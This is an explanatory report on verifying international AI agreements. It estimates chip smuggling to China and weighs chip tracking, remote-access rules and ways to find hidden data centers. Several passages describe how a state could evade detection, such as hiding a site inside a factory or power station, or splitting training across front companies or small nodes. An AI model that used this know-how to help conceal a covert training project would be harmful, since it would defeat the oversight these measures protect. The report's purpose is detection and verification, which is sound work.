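Epoch AI combines two estimates of smuggling to China. The first starts from indictments and press reports, which cover about 157,000 chips (282,000 H100e). Epoch AI discounts this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. For Super Micro, it assumes that servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion arrived, and for Megaspeed, between zero and 50,000 chips. It then divides the result by about 25%, its estimate of the share of all diversion that has become public.

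To illustrate with round numbers, if half of the 282,000 H100e reached China, and that half made up a quarter of the total, the total would be about 560,000. Epoch AI's simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input, has a median of 530,000.

There is little direct evidence for the 25% detection rate. Epoch AI bases it partly on the detection rates it uses for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender once can reveal all earlier shipments. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%. In the round-number version, the total would be 176,000 H100e at a rate of 80% and 1.4 million at 10%, so this guess accounts for most of the uncertainty.

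The other estimate is based on sales in the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells, an approach it takes from CNAS. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale, 75 vendors and 1,600 chips, give about 120,000 chips. Epoch AI then scales the result up because it thinks about 18% of smuggled chips bypass such vendors. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025.

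Epoch AI averages the two, with more weight on the first, to reach its median of 660,000 H100e and its 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock.

CNAS covers only 2024 and estimates a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It simulates two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies, buy in bulk from server builders or chip makers, and re-export some of the chips. CNAS bases the number of such fronts and the size of their orders on known cases where it can.

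As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI compares its results with those of CNAS and with a later projection for 2025 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology:

| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
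|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. ChinaTalk built its projection on CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI modelled its black-market estimate on CNAS's work, so a mistake in CNAS's assumptions could affect all three.

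Epoch AI's two estimates also draw on much of the same reporting and include some of the same chips. Averaging them narrows the range, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent. The diversion estimate depends heavily on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e listed.

The direction of the bias is hard to know. If large schemes are easier to detect than small ones, dividing by 25% adds large unseen schemes that may not exist. Vendors may also exaggerate their stock, or several may advertise the same chips. But a buyer who arranges smuggling privately never appears in the marketplace. This last gap matters most for covert AI projects, because a government hiding one would have good reason to avoid brokers who advertise.

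Most smuggled chips probably go to ordinary companies that want better hardware, so only part of the 660,000 H100e missing from the records is likely to serve hidden projects. If a quarter of smuggling is detected within about two years, the detection rate is about 13% a year, close to the invented 10% for chip accounting. But that is the chance of detecting the smuggling, and finding the site that uses the chips takes further work.

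### Trackers, location checks and inspections

In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put trackers into some shipments of AI servers that they suspected smugglers would divert. A tracker shows where a box or server is until somebody finds and removes it. Trackers are useful for building a case against a known suspect but impractical for watching millions of chips for years.

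Location verification uses a chip's own responses as evidence of where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses trusted "landmark" servers in known places. A landmark sends the chip a message and measures how long the chip takes to reply with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away and cannot be in China.

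An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. A slow reply is therefore ambiguous, as is no reply. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it on a machine near the landmark. A hidden site would presumably keep its chips offline. Inspectors would then know the serial numbers and last owners of the chips that had stopped responding, but not where the chips had gone.

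Nvidia already has a tool of this general kind, Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the world's 20 million. Nvidia has not announced penalties for customers who don't comply, TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports.

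Nvidia will also keep visiting customers after delivery. The replicas in the Super Micro case suggest that these visits should include switching on a random sample of servers and reading the chips' identifiers electronically. Engineers sometimes visit anyway to check installation. Epoch AI cites a $120 million server order for a Chinese appliance company that was large enough to require such an inspection by Nvidia staff.

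Money also limits enforcement. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, had about $55 million a year for enforcement.

### The state of US legislation

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the bill would accept site inspections, sworn statements from companies or a signal from the chip. The signal is the hardest of these to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September 2026 that it was also the cheapest. Sworn statements would add little, since Company-1 allegedly supplied false documents for more than a year.

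The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026, saying its requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*.

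Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that, on the same day, the last of the congressional leaders whose consent was needed agreed to put the bill into the annual defense act. Two related bills go with it. The AI Overwatch Act would, for at least 18 months, bar sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Congress has not yet passed this year's defense act, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

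The Chip Security Act would give officials a way to locate chips but not to disable diverted ones. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a license before connecting. Neither measure would affect chips that China designs and makes itself.

### Chips that China makes itself

Undeclared domestic production is one of the two hardest gaps to close. SMIC fabricates AI chips for Huawei inside China, and neither company has to show its records to a foreign government. Outsiders must estimate the output:

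Chips per year = wafers per month × 12 × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

Yield is the share of dies that work. Suppose a hidden production line processes 1,000 wafers a month, a small number for a modern factory. Each wafer holds 60 large dies, of which 40% work, and each chip uses two working dies and has 0.8 times the computing power of an H100. The line would make 144,000 chips a year, or about 115,000 H100e, and could supply the invented project in about two months. Output would be 58,000 H100e with a yield of 20% and 173,000 with a yield of 60%, so an outsider who knew everything except the yield would still be uncertain about output by a factor of three.

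A declared factory could also hide chips by understating its yield. If it processed 10,000 wafers a month, reporting a yield one percentage point too low would hide about 29,000 H100e a year. Counting wafers would not reveal this, so inspectors would need to watch the factory test finished dies and destroy rejects.

Foreign companies' sales of lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provide a check on estimates of Chinese chip production. A Chinese factory that depends on foreign lithography machines can process only as many wafers as those machines allow, and ASML knows how many it has sold. China still accounts for about 20% of ASML's revenue this year, according to Eastland. The leading HBM producers are in South Korea and the United States, so large purchases for AI chips should appear in their records. Both checks become less reliable as Chinese companies learn to make their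 own machines and memory.

Export controls can make this kind of monitoring harder. An earlier version of the Match Act would have stopped ASML's staff from servicing restricted machines in China, while the current version would require them to ask for permission. A ban might slow Chinese chipmaking, but it would also remove some of the few foreigners who regularly see the machines at work.

### Stockpiles from before an agreement

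The other gap that is hard to close is chips that a government sets aside before an agreement begins. Nobody has to account for them when they are made or sold, and the government can leave them out of its first declaration under the agreement. Chips in a warehouse use no power and give off no heat, so satellites and electricity records won't reveal them until the owner switches them on.

A covert project could also use legally bought chips. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies had legally bought about $18 billion worth of Nvidia's less powerful H20 chips, or some 220,000 H100e, before the American government restricted them in April 2025. A Chinese government project could draw on those, on Huawei's chips and on smuggled ones, so the relevant pool is China's whole stock of about two million H100e. The American government could likewise draw on the much larger stock in its own country.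 The AI 2040 scenario's estimate, covered in a later section, includes a range for such diversion.

A stockpile of chips loses value quickly in an open race because newer chips are so much better, but it may become more useful during a pause. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, 20,000 chips could do after two years what takes 180,000 today. A pause would probably slow this improvement, since researchers need compute to test new methods, but might not stop it.

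The best remedy is probably to make the accounting retroactive. Parties could declare every advanced chip they have acquired since, say, 2022, and inspectors could compare the declarations with the sales records of Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers. This should work fairly well for imported chips, but it would work badly for Chinese-made chips from the same years, because inspectors would have to trust old factory records or estimate production from the number of chipmaking machines.

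### Rented compute

A project can also rent its chips. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to use advanced chips in other countries' data centers, and Epoch AI excludes this use from its smuggling estimate. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its export rules. The firm suggests the new rule restricting remote access may therefore stretch the agency's legal authority.

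The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that the supplier knows will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another restricted country. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, equates the limit to about 750 H100s. At 40% of their peak rate, 750 H100s would need just over a year to reach 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

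Splitting the work among several buildings does not avoid the limit if the sites share resources, balance workloads or replicate data, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers customers who train models on behalf of a restricted company. Suppliers must find out who ultimately owns a data center's customers. If the data center won't provide this information, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

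A customer might still split a training run across accounts or providers that appear unconnected. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank transfers to stay below reporting limits. They propose detecting it with data most cloud providers already collect.

Seferis and Fist's method first sorts individual jobs by three measures, each with its own threshold: total operations, operations per second and the bandwidth between servers. It classifies a job as training if it exceeds all three thresholds, and as possible training if it exceeds one or two. If the law requires reports above 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist would set the threshold for a single job at 10^24, to catch fairly small pieces of a larger training run.

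The method then adds up the suspicious jobs. For jobs that run one after another, it sums a customer's operations and computes the average speed. For jobs that run at the same time, it checks whether they exchange large amounts of data and, if so, treats them as one job. The speed limit should be low enough that a customer who stays below it would need at least three years to train a frontier model. For a run of 10^26 operations, that limit equals the speed of about 2,600 H100s at 40% of peak.

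Disguising a training job should not help much, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training needs. Seferis and Fist accept that this approach will cause false alarms and consider the extra inspections worthwhile.

Seferis and Fist say detection could fail if training needed almost no communication between sites. Experiments they cite cut communication about 500-fold, but only for models of up to a billion parameters on four servers. Prime Intellect, a decentralized-training company, has since used a similar method for a ten-billion-parameter model. Seferis and Fist argue that training at frontier scale would still produce a large and regular flow of data even if communication were cut a thousandfold.

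The regularity of the traffic between sites is better evidence of distributed training than its volume. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, which take up 200 gigabytes, and the sites exchange them once every 500 steps over a million steps. That makes 2,000 exchanges, or 400 terabytes. Over 100 days the average is about 370 megabits per second, which many legitimate cloud customers exceed. A provider would have to notice the repeated bursts, or act whenever a job that looks like training sends any data outside.

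A more basic weakness is that the method adds up jobs by customer. If several front companies each run one stage and pass the partly trained model along, the providers cannot connect the stages unless they know who is behind each account. Seferis and Fist assume that identity checks will reveal this, that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier training run, and that these providers will share their reports. They argue from these assumptions and do not test the method on real workloads.

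The case of Megaspeed makes it harder to assume that providers will report honestly. This little-known company imported at least 136,000 chips, and its stock of them is now in dispute. A provider that took part in a covert project could omit the job from its reports, and inspectors would then have to detect the omission by comparing the provider's chips and power use with the work it declared.

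## Finding undeclared data centers: construction, power, heat and networks

If a ledger shows that 20,000 chips are missing, somebody still has to find the building that holds them. How hard that is depends first on what a large AI site looks like when its owner isn't trying to hide it.

### What a large site shows from outside

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites supply free images at a resolution of 10 meters, meaning each pixel covers ground 10 meters wide. That is enough to show that someone has cleared a field. Analysts need a resolution of 50 centimeters or better to identify equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Infrared satellites measure heat. Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echo, so they also work at night and through cloud.

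| Feature | What can reveal it | Ordinary facilities that look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared land, foundations, roofs | Optical images at 10 m; radar | Warehouse, factory |
| Substation and transmission lines | Optical images at 50 cm; utility records | Substation for a factory or town |
| Backup generators in rows | Optical images at 50 cm; air-quality permits | Hospital; rows of shipping containers |
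| Cooling towers and chillers | Optical images at 50 cm, or better than 30 cm to count small fans | Cold store, chemical plant, large office |
| Water use | Water permits and utility records | Food plant, paper mill |
| Heat | Infrared satellites at 3.5 to 100 m; drones | Foundry, bakery, heated greenhouse |
| Fiber links | Trenching permits, telecom companies' records; almost invisible once buried | Any business park |
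| Fences, gates, guard posts | Optical images at 50 cm | Prison, depot, military store |

Most of these features are weak evidence of a data center on their own. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together, because warehouses and factories rarely have all three. Warehouses also tend to have trucks and loading bays around their edges. But the signs vary by country. Substations in China are often inside plain rectangular buildings, so an analyst who learned from American sites could miss them.

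Construction is easier to see than operation. The Federation of American Scientists found fenced construction yards at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, in an image from May 2024, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. Khazna said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month show unfinished foundations. A rival's analysts could have made both observations without permission, though they could not have known from the early images that the yards were for a data center.

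A data center's outside changes little once it is finished, so the chance of noticing it is probably highest during construction. A site usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, though Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says that Colossus 2, a large site in Tennessee, took 12. In the invented model, satellites had the same 5% chance of finding the project every year. A better version would put most of that chance in the first two years.

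Analysts disagree about how much infrared adds. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls it particularly promising because computing hardware gives off a lot of heat. Scher and Thiergart add that a data center may stay in a narrow temperature range all day, while most buildings warm and cool. The obstacle has been resolution. One thermal pixel from Landsat-8, an American satellite, covers 10,000 square meters, but a hall for 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 square meters. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 meters and would show the same hall in about 160 pixels.

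Infrared works best on a building that analysts already suspect, because a warm roof on an unknown building shows only that something inside gives off heat. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone flight over a 50-megawatt hall that was supposed to have started up in October 2025. The cooling units were in place, but the roof was uniformly cold, so SynMax, which sells such monitoring, concluded that the hall was not yet running.

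Electricity records have a similar limit, because data centers, smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines all draw large loads that hardly change between day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A utility with a steady 30-megawatt customer therefore has no particular reason for alarm. A foreign government would also need the utility's cooperation or a way to steal its records.

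Even after a building is correctly identified as a data center, its purpose may remain unclear. Scher and Thiergart think it is unlikely that AI data centers can be distinguished from other data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and the number has certainly grown since.

### How much power a given amount of compute needs

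xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 200,000 chips and a published capacity of 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, close to the 1.4 used so far. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives the same ratio, with 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. At that ratio, a site with 500,000 H100e would draw 750 megawatts, three-quarters of the output of a large power plant.

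Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing. Nvidia's B200, common in the sites that opened in 2025 and 2026, draws about 1.2 kilowatts in its densest racks. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 1.74 to include the rest of the computing equipment, then by 1.2 for cooling and other overheads at the most efficient operators, which gives about 2.5 kilowatts per B200. Each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so one H100e now takes about 1 kilowatt, and the site with 500,000 H100e would draw about 500 megawatts instead of 750.

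The comparison also includes two sites that Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that in the third quarter of 2028 Google's site in Nebraska will hold 904,000 H100e on 395 megawatts of IT power, which is the power for the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts. The table adds 20% to both power figures for overheads.

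| Hardware | Power per H100e | 500,000 H100e | 20,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend chips at Horinger, 2026 | 2.5 kW | 1,260 MW | 50 MW |
| Colossus | 1.5 kW | 750 MW | 30 MW |
| Nvidia B200 | 1.0 kW | 500 MW | 20 MW |
| Google's mix at Omaha, projected for 2028 | 0.5 kW | 260 MW | 10 MW |

The same amount of compute can therefore draw five times as much power on one kind of hardware as on another. Export controls incidentally help searchers, because a Chinese project that has to use domestic chips needs a bigger substation and more cooling than one with smuggled Nvidia chips.

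Data centers are also becoming more efficient. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site doubles every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. Compute per watt at the largest sites is thus growing by about 40% a year, and the power needed for a given amount of compute is falling by about 30%. On that trend, a project with 20,000 H100e that needs 30 megawatts today would need about 10 in three years. By the earlier estimate, the operations needed for a given ability also fall each year, which would reduce the power needed further.

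These figures are capacities, so a meter would show less. Epoch AI says average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, or 18 to 24 megawatts for a 30-megawatt site.

### How well open-source analysts do now

Epoch AI runs the most detailed public search for AI data centers. Its analysts usually learn of a site from a company announcement, news story, permit or social media post, and only then turn to satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and identified the buildings as Amazon's because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

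Analysts estimate a site's size from its cooling equipment. At Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Its model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

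At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is implausibly high for one building. Epoch AI now thinks that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Converting power to compute adds more uncertainty if the chips are unknown. The 170 megawatts at Horinger support the equivalent of 81,000 H100s with Huawei's chips, but would support the equivalent of about 200,000 with B200s.

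Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten still cited 15%. Much of the rise probably came from extra work by analysts, since the satellites had changed little.

The 46% figure does not measure the chance of finding a hidden site. Much of the missing half is not hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and has looked hardest in the United States. It acknowledges that it misses many data centers below 100 megawatts. But the sites it did find mostly belong to owners who file permits and talk to reporters, which the owner of a covert project would not do. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably identify even very large data centers from images alone without knowing roughly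 where to look.

Some openly built sites are also hard to assess. The standard Amazon Web Services building has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

The best evidence for a search without leads comes from the researcher Joshua Clymer's test of an image classifier, the only open study behind Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt threshold. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a very small sample, and a classifier that found half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The study also did not test disguised data centers.

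A search of a whole country would also produce false alarms. If software examined a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have to rule out 1,000 buildings, many of them with more detailed images or a second sensor. An intelligence agency could do this. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometer, so a single pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometers would cost at least $144 million. That is too expensive for a nonprofit but a small sum for a government, and governments also have their own satellites.

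The invented model's 5% annual chance of detection by satellite images therefore looks too low for an undisguised 28-megawatt site, if an agency runs such a search. It may be too high for a site hidden inside another structure.

### The planned data centers in Xinjiang

Documents can reveal planned data centers to outsiders. In 2025, Bloomberg reporters investigated data centers in western China by reading investment approvals, tenders and company filings from Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai, as Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* recounts. They found plans for 39 data centers with more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, which American rules barred from sale to China. About 80,500 of the chips were to go to one state-owned site in Yiwu County, where they would need about 120 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts each.

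The documents named the chips because the operators wanted approval for a specific machine, so nobody had to infer the hardware from cooling fans. One company, Nyocor, planned 625 servers with eight chips each, starting with 250 servers.

Bloomberg saw construction continuing at Yiwu but found no direct proof that the sites had the chips or would get them. People familiar with American investigations doubted that any smuggling network could deliver over 100,000 chips, and two senior Biden administration officials estimated that the number of restricted chips in China was closer to 25,000. Epoch AI's later median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents makes a supply of that size less implausible, but it doesn't show that any went to Xinjiang.

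Satellite images could narrow this down. If the cooling equipment at Yiwu could handle only 20 megawatts, the site could not be running 80,500 H100s, and a cold roof would mean it was not running at all. But the investigation began with public tenders, and a government that wanted to hide the sites could have kept those secret.

### Sites inside factories, military bases and mountains

Teague and colleagues consider an ordinary industrial building the easiest disguise for a covert data center, because trucks can deliver equipment in normal shipments, workers can come and go without attracting attention, and there is little unusual construction. A cooling tower is suspicious on a 2,000-square-meter building but unremarkable on a big factory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings.

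The remaining check is to compare the factory's electricity use with its output. A smelter uses roughly 14 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne of aluminum, so a 30-megawatt data center running inside it all year would use enough to make about 19,000 tonnes. An inspector with the power bills and sales records could find that discrepancy. It would be very hard to see from orbit, and in a smelter that makes several hundred thousand tonnes a year, the extra few percent of electricity use could pass for inefficiency.

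On a military base, fences and guards attract no notice, there may be no public permits, and an agreement may keep inspectors out. But intelligence services have regularly photographed rivals' bases for decades, so they would probably notice a new substation or a row of chillers sooner there than in an industrial park. Working out what the new equipment is for is harder, since armed forces also run ordinary data centers.

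An underground data hall is hidden from view, but it still needs shafts or pipes to carry its heat to the surface in air or water, because rock conducts heat far too slowly to absorb 30 megawatts for years. Digging also leaves traces. If 20,000 H100e need 4,000 square meters of floor and a chamber 6 meters high, workers must remove 24,000 cubic meters of rock, which swells to perhaps 36,000 once broken, or about 2,400 truckloads. In an existing mine, the owner could avoid most of this digging or pass it off as normal work.

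Intelligence services already use geophysical methods to detect underground construction, as Scher and Thiergart note. Sensors pick up vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions from below. They have to be close to the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country. Damping the machinery could also defeat the sensors. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow is a precedent for a site under a mountain.

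The sea floor is a less likely place to hide a data center. Companies have put small data centers there, and Teague and colleagues estimated what one with 100,000 H100e would require. They assume 75 to 100 sealed pods spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares, with a cable from the shore supplying 150 to 200 megawatts. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be difficult. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. To fix many of the faults in such clusters, somebody has to unplug and clean a connector by hand.

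Finding a working underwater site would still be hard. Teague and colleagues calculate that a current of about 0.17 meters per second would keep warming at the surface below 0.3°C, within natural variation, even in an extreme case. Most open coasts have faster currents than that. The hum of the transformers might carry 5 to 20 kilometers, so a listening device would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters, where ships and wind farms hum at the same frequencies. Analysts would have a better chance of detecting the site earlier, while its power cable is being laid. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cable that such a site needs, and analysts can follow them by radar and transponder signals.

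### Sites with their own power

An owner can avoid grid records by generating electricity on site. Koopmanschap and Barten call this relatively straightforward at any scale and expect it to look more normal as governments encourage data centers to supply their own power.

The power plant, however, is also visible from above. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35. Local opponents had arranged the flight, although the Federation of American Scientists says satellite images would also have worked. Turbines have round exhaust stacks and large air inlets, and they need a gas pipeline. Solar power takes a lot of land. A site that draws 30 megawatts around the clock needs about 120 megawatts of panels if they average a quarter of their peak output. Those panels would cover some 240 hectares, and the site would also need batteries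 for the night.

A hidden site beside an existing power station is harder to detect. The station already has transformers, cooling water, fences and a large heat output, and the owner can take electricity before it reaches the grid. A 30-megawatt load is 3% of a one-gigawatt plant's output, about the size of an ordinary fluctuation. An outsider would need accurate figures for both the fuel burned and the electricity delivered to notice it. A 500-megawatt load would be much harder to explain, since it would take half the plant's output.

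### Many small sites linked over networks

Training a model at one site leaves little trace on outside networks. The heavy traffic runs between chips in the same building. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the rest, such as downloads of data and software, is modest and easy to conceal. Splitting the work over many sites leaves more of a trace, because the sites have to exchange data over links that somebody else may operate.

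MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines the extreme version, a network of sites so small that no agreement requires their owners to register them. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, and its staff drafted an agreement for one in 2025. The draft requires owners to register any set of chips with more than 16 H100e. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network.

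The last clause already forbids distributed training, but inspectors would still need a way to find violators. Someone could secretly set up thousands of nodes, each with no more than 16 H100e, and deny everything if inspectors found one. MIRI chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than almost any home or office connection and slower than the links inside an AI data center. It assumed that training a dangerous model over slower links would be impractical.

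Recent work on low-communication training weakens that assumption. In these methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites exchange results. The 100-billion-parameter example in the previous section needed an average of only about 1.5% of the bandwidth that MIRI's 25-gigabit limit allows, so the limit would not stop such a run. The exchanges came 72 minutes apart, and a 1-gigabit business line would carry each one in 27 minutes.

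MIRI came to a similar view after reviewing the research and building a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger networks. It proposes a second limit, based on memory, under which any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would also have to register.

Memory matters because training a model usually takes around 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.6 terabytes for 100 billion parameters. A node under the new memory limit cannot hold that much, so the owner would have to train a smaller model or split each copy across several nodes, which would then need to communicate at every step. Without the memory limit, a node could hold much larger models by using chips such as Nvidia's H20, which has 96 gigabytes of memory but only about 15% of an H100's speed. A node with 107 H20s would have ten terabytes of memory and count as only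 16 H100e, whereas the memory limit would allow it just 13 H20s.

MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many nodes. Those figures must depend on which chips the violator has, because someone with only H100s could put 16 in a node both before and after the change.

MIRI concludes that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. A frontier-scale network would need tens of thousands of nodes, and technicians would have to visit each one, so MIRI thinks it impossible to be sure that no technician would report it. Inspectors who found one node might trace the others. Since the agreement would begin by locating nearly all existing chips, few would be left for hidden nodes.

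The argument is strongest for very large projects. At 16 H100e per node, a project with 500,000 H100e needs 31,250 nodes, but the invented project, with 20,000, needs only 1,250. Each node draws about as much power as a small supermarket. If one technician could look after 25 nodes, the invented project would need 50 technicians, and it has a staff of 200. Satellites and power records would be useless for finding such nodes, so detection would depend almost entirely on missing chips, people who talk, and data traffic between nodes.

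It is less certain that the network would produce a useful model. The experiments described earlier stopped at ten billion parameters. Going from there to 1,250 nodes and 100 billion parameters is a long extrapolation, and MIRI's simulator also relies on it. As of April 2026, MIRI had published only a summary of this work, so outsiders could not yet check how the simulator's results would change if low-communication methods improved. MIRI was also assessing its own draft agreement, and its conclusion assumes that the agreement is in force and that the initial count finds nearly all the currently untraced chips.

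## People, purchases and communications as sources of detection

Satellite images and power records can lead analysts to a building and suggest how many chips it holds, but they can't show whether the chips are training a frontier model or how close the work is to completion. The project's staff know these things, and its computers record them. Its suppliers and banks know at least part of what it has bought.

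### How many people a hidden project needs

The hypothetical project employs 200 people. The breakdown below is also hypothetical, though arithmetic supports parts of it. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for shifts and leave, so 40 guards can fill eight posts. Technicians must also work day and night, because 20,000 chips would have nine or ten unexpected interruptions a day at the rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run.

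| Role | People | Know the purpose | What the rest could still report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 30 | 30 | – |
| Engineers (software, chips, network) | 50 | 20 | A very large training job is running |
| Technicians (power, cooling, repairs) | 60 | 0 | The building is full of AI chips |
| Guards | 40 | 0 | The site is secret and who visits it |
| Officials and managers | 20 | 10 | Budgets, names, locations |
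| Total | 200 | 60 | |
| Builders, first year only | 300 | 0 | Unusual power and cooling for the kind of building |

A project with 500,000 H100e might need 1,500 technicians, if their number grew in proportion to the chips, but not many more researchers than a smaller project. Most of the people added as a project grows could therefore reveal the site but not its purpose.

### The chance that somebody talks

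The best-known model of leaks comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, who wanted to show that popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, would need too many people to stay secret. Suppose each of N people has a probability p of exposing the secret in a year, on purpose or by accident. Grimes calculates the chance L of exposure within t years in two steps:

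φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

The first line gives the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, which the second line uses as a constant rate. Grimes estimates p from three American secrets that were exposed, assuming that each had reached a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out.

| Case | People | Years | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
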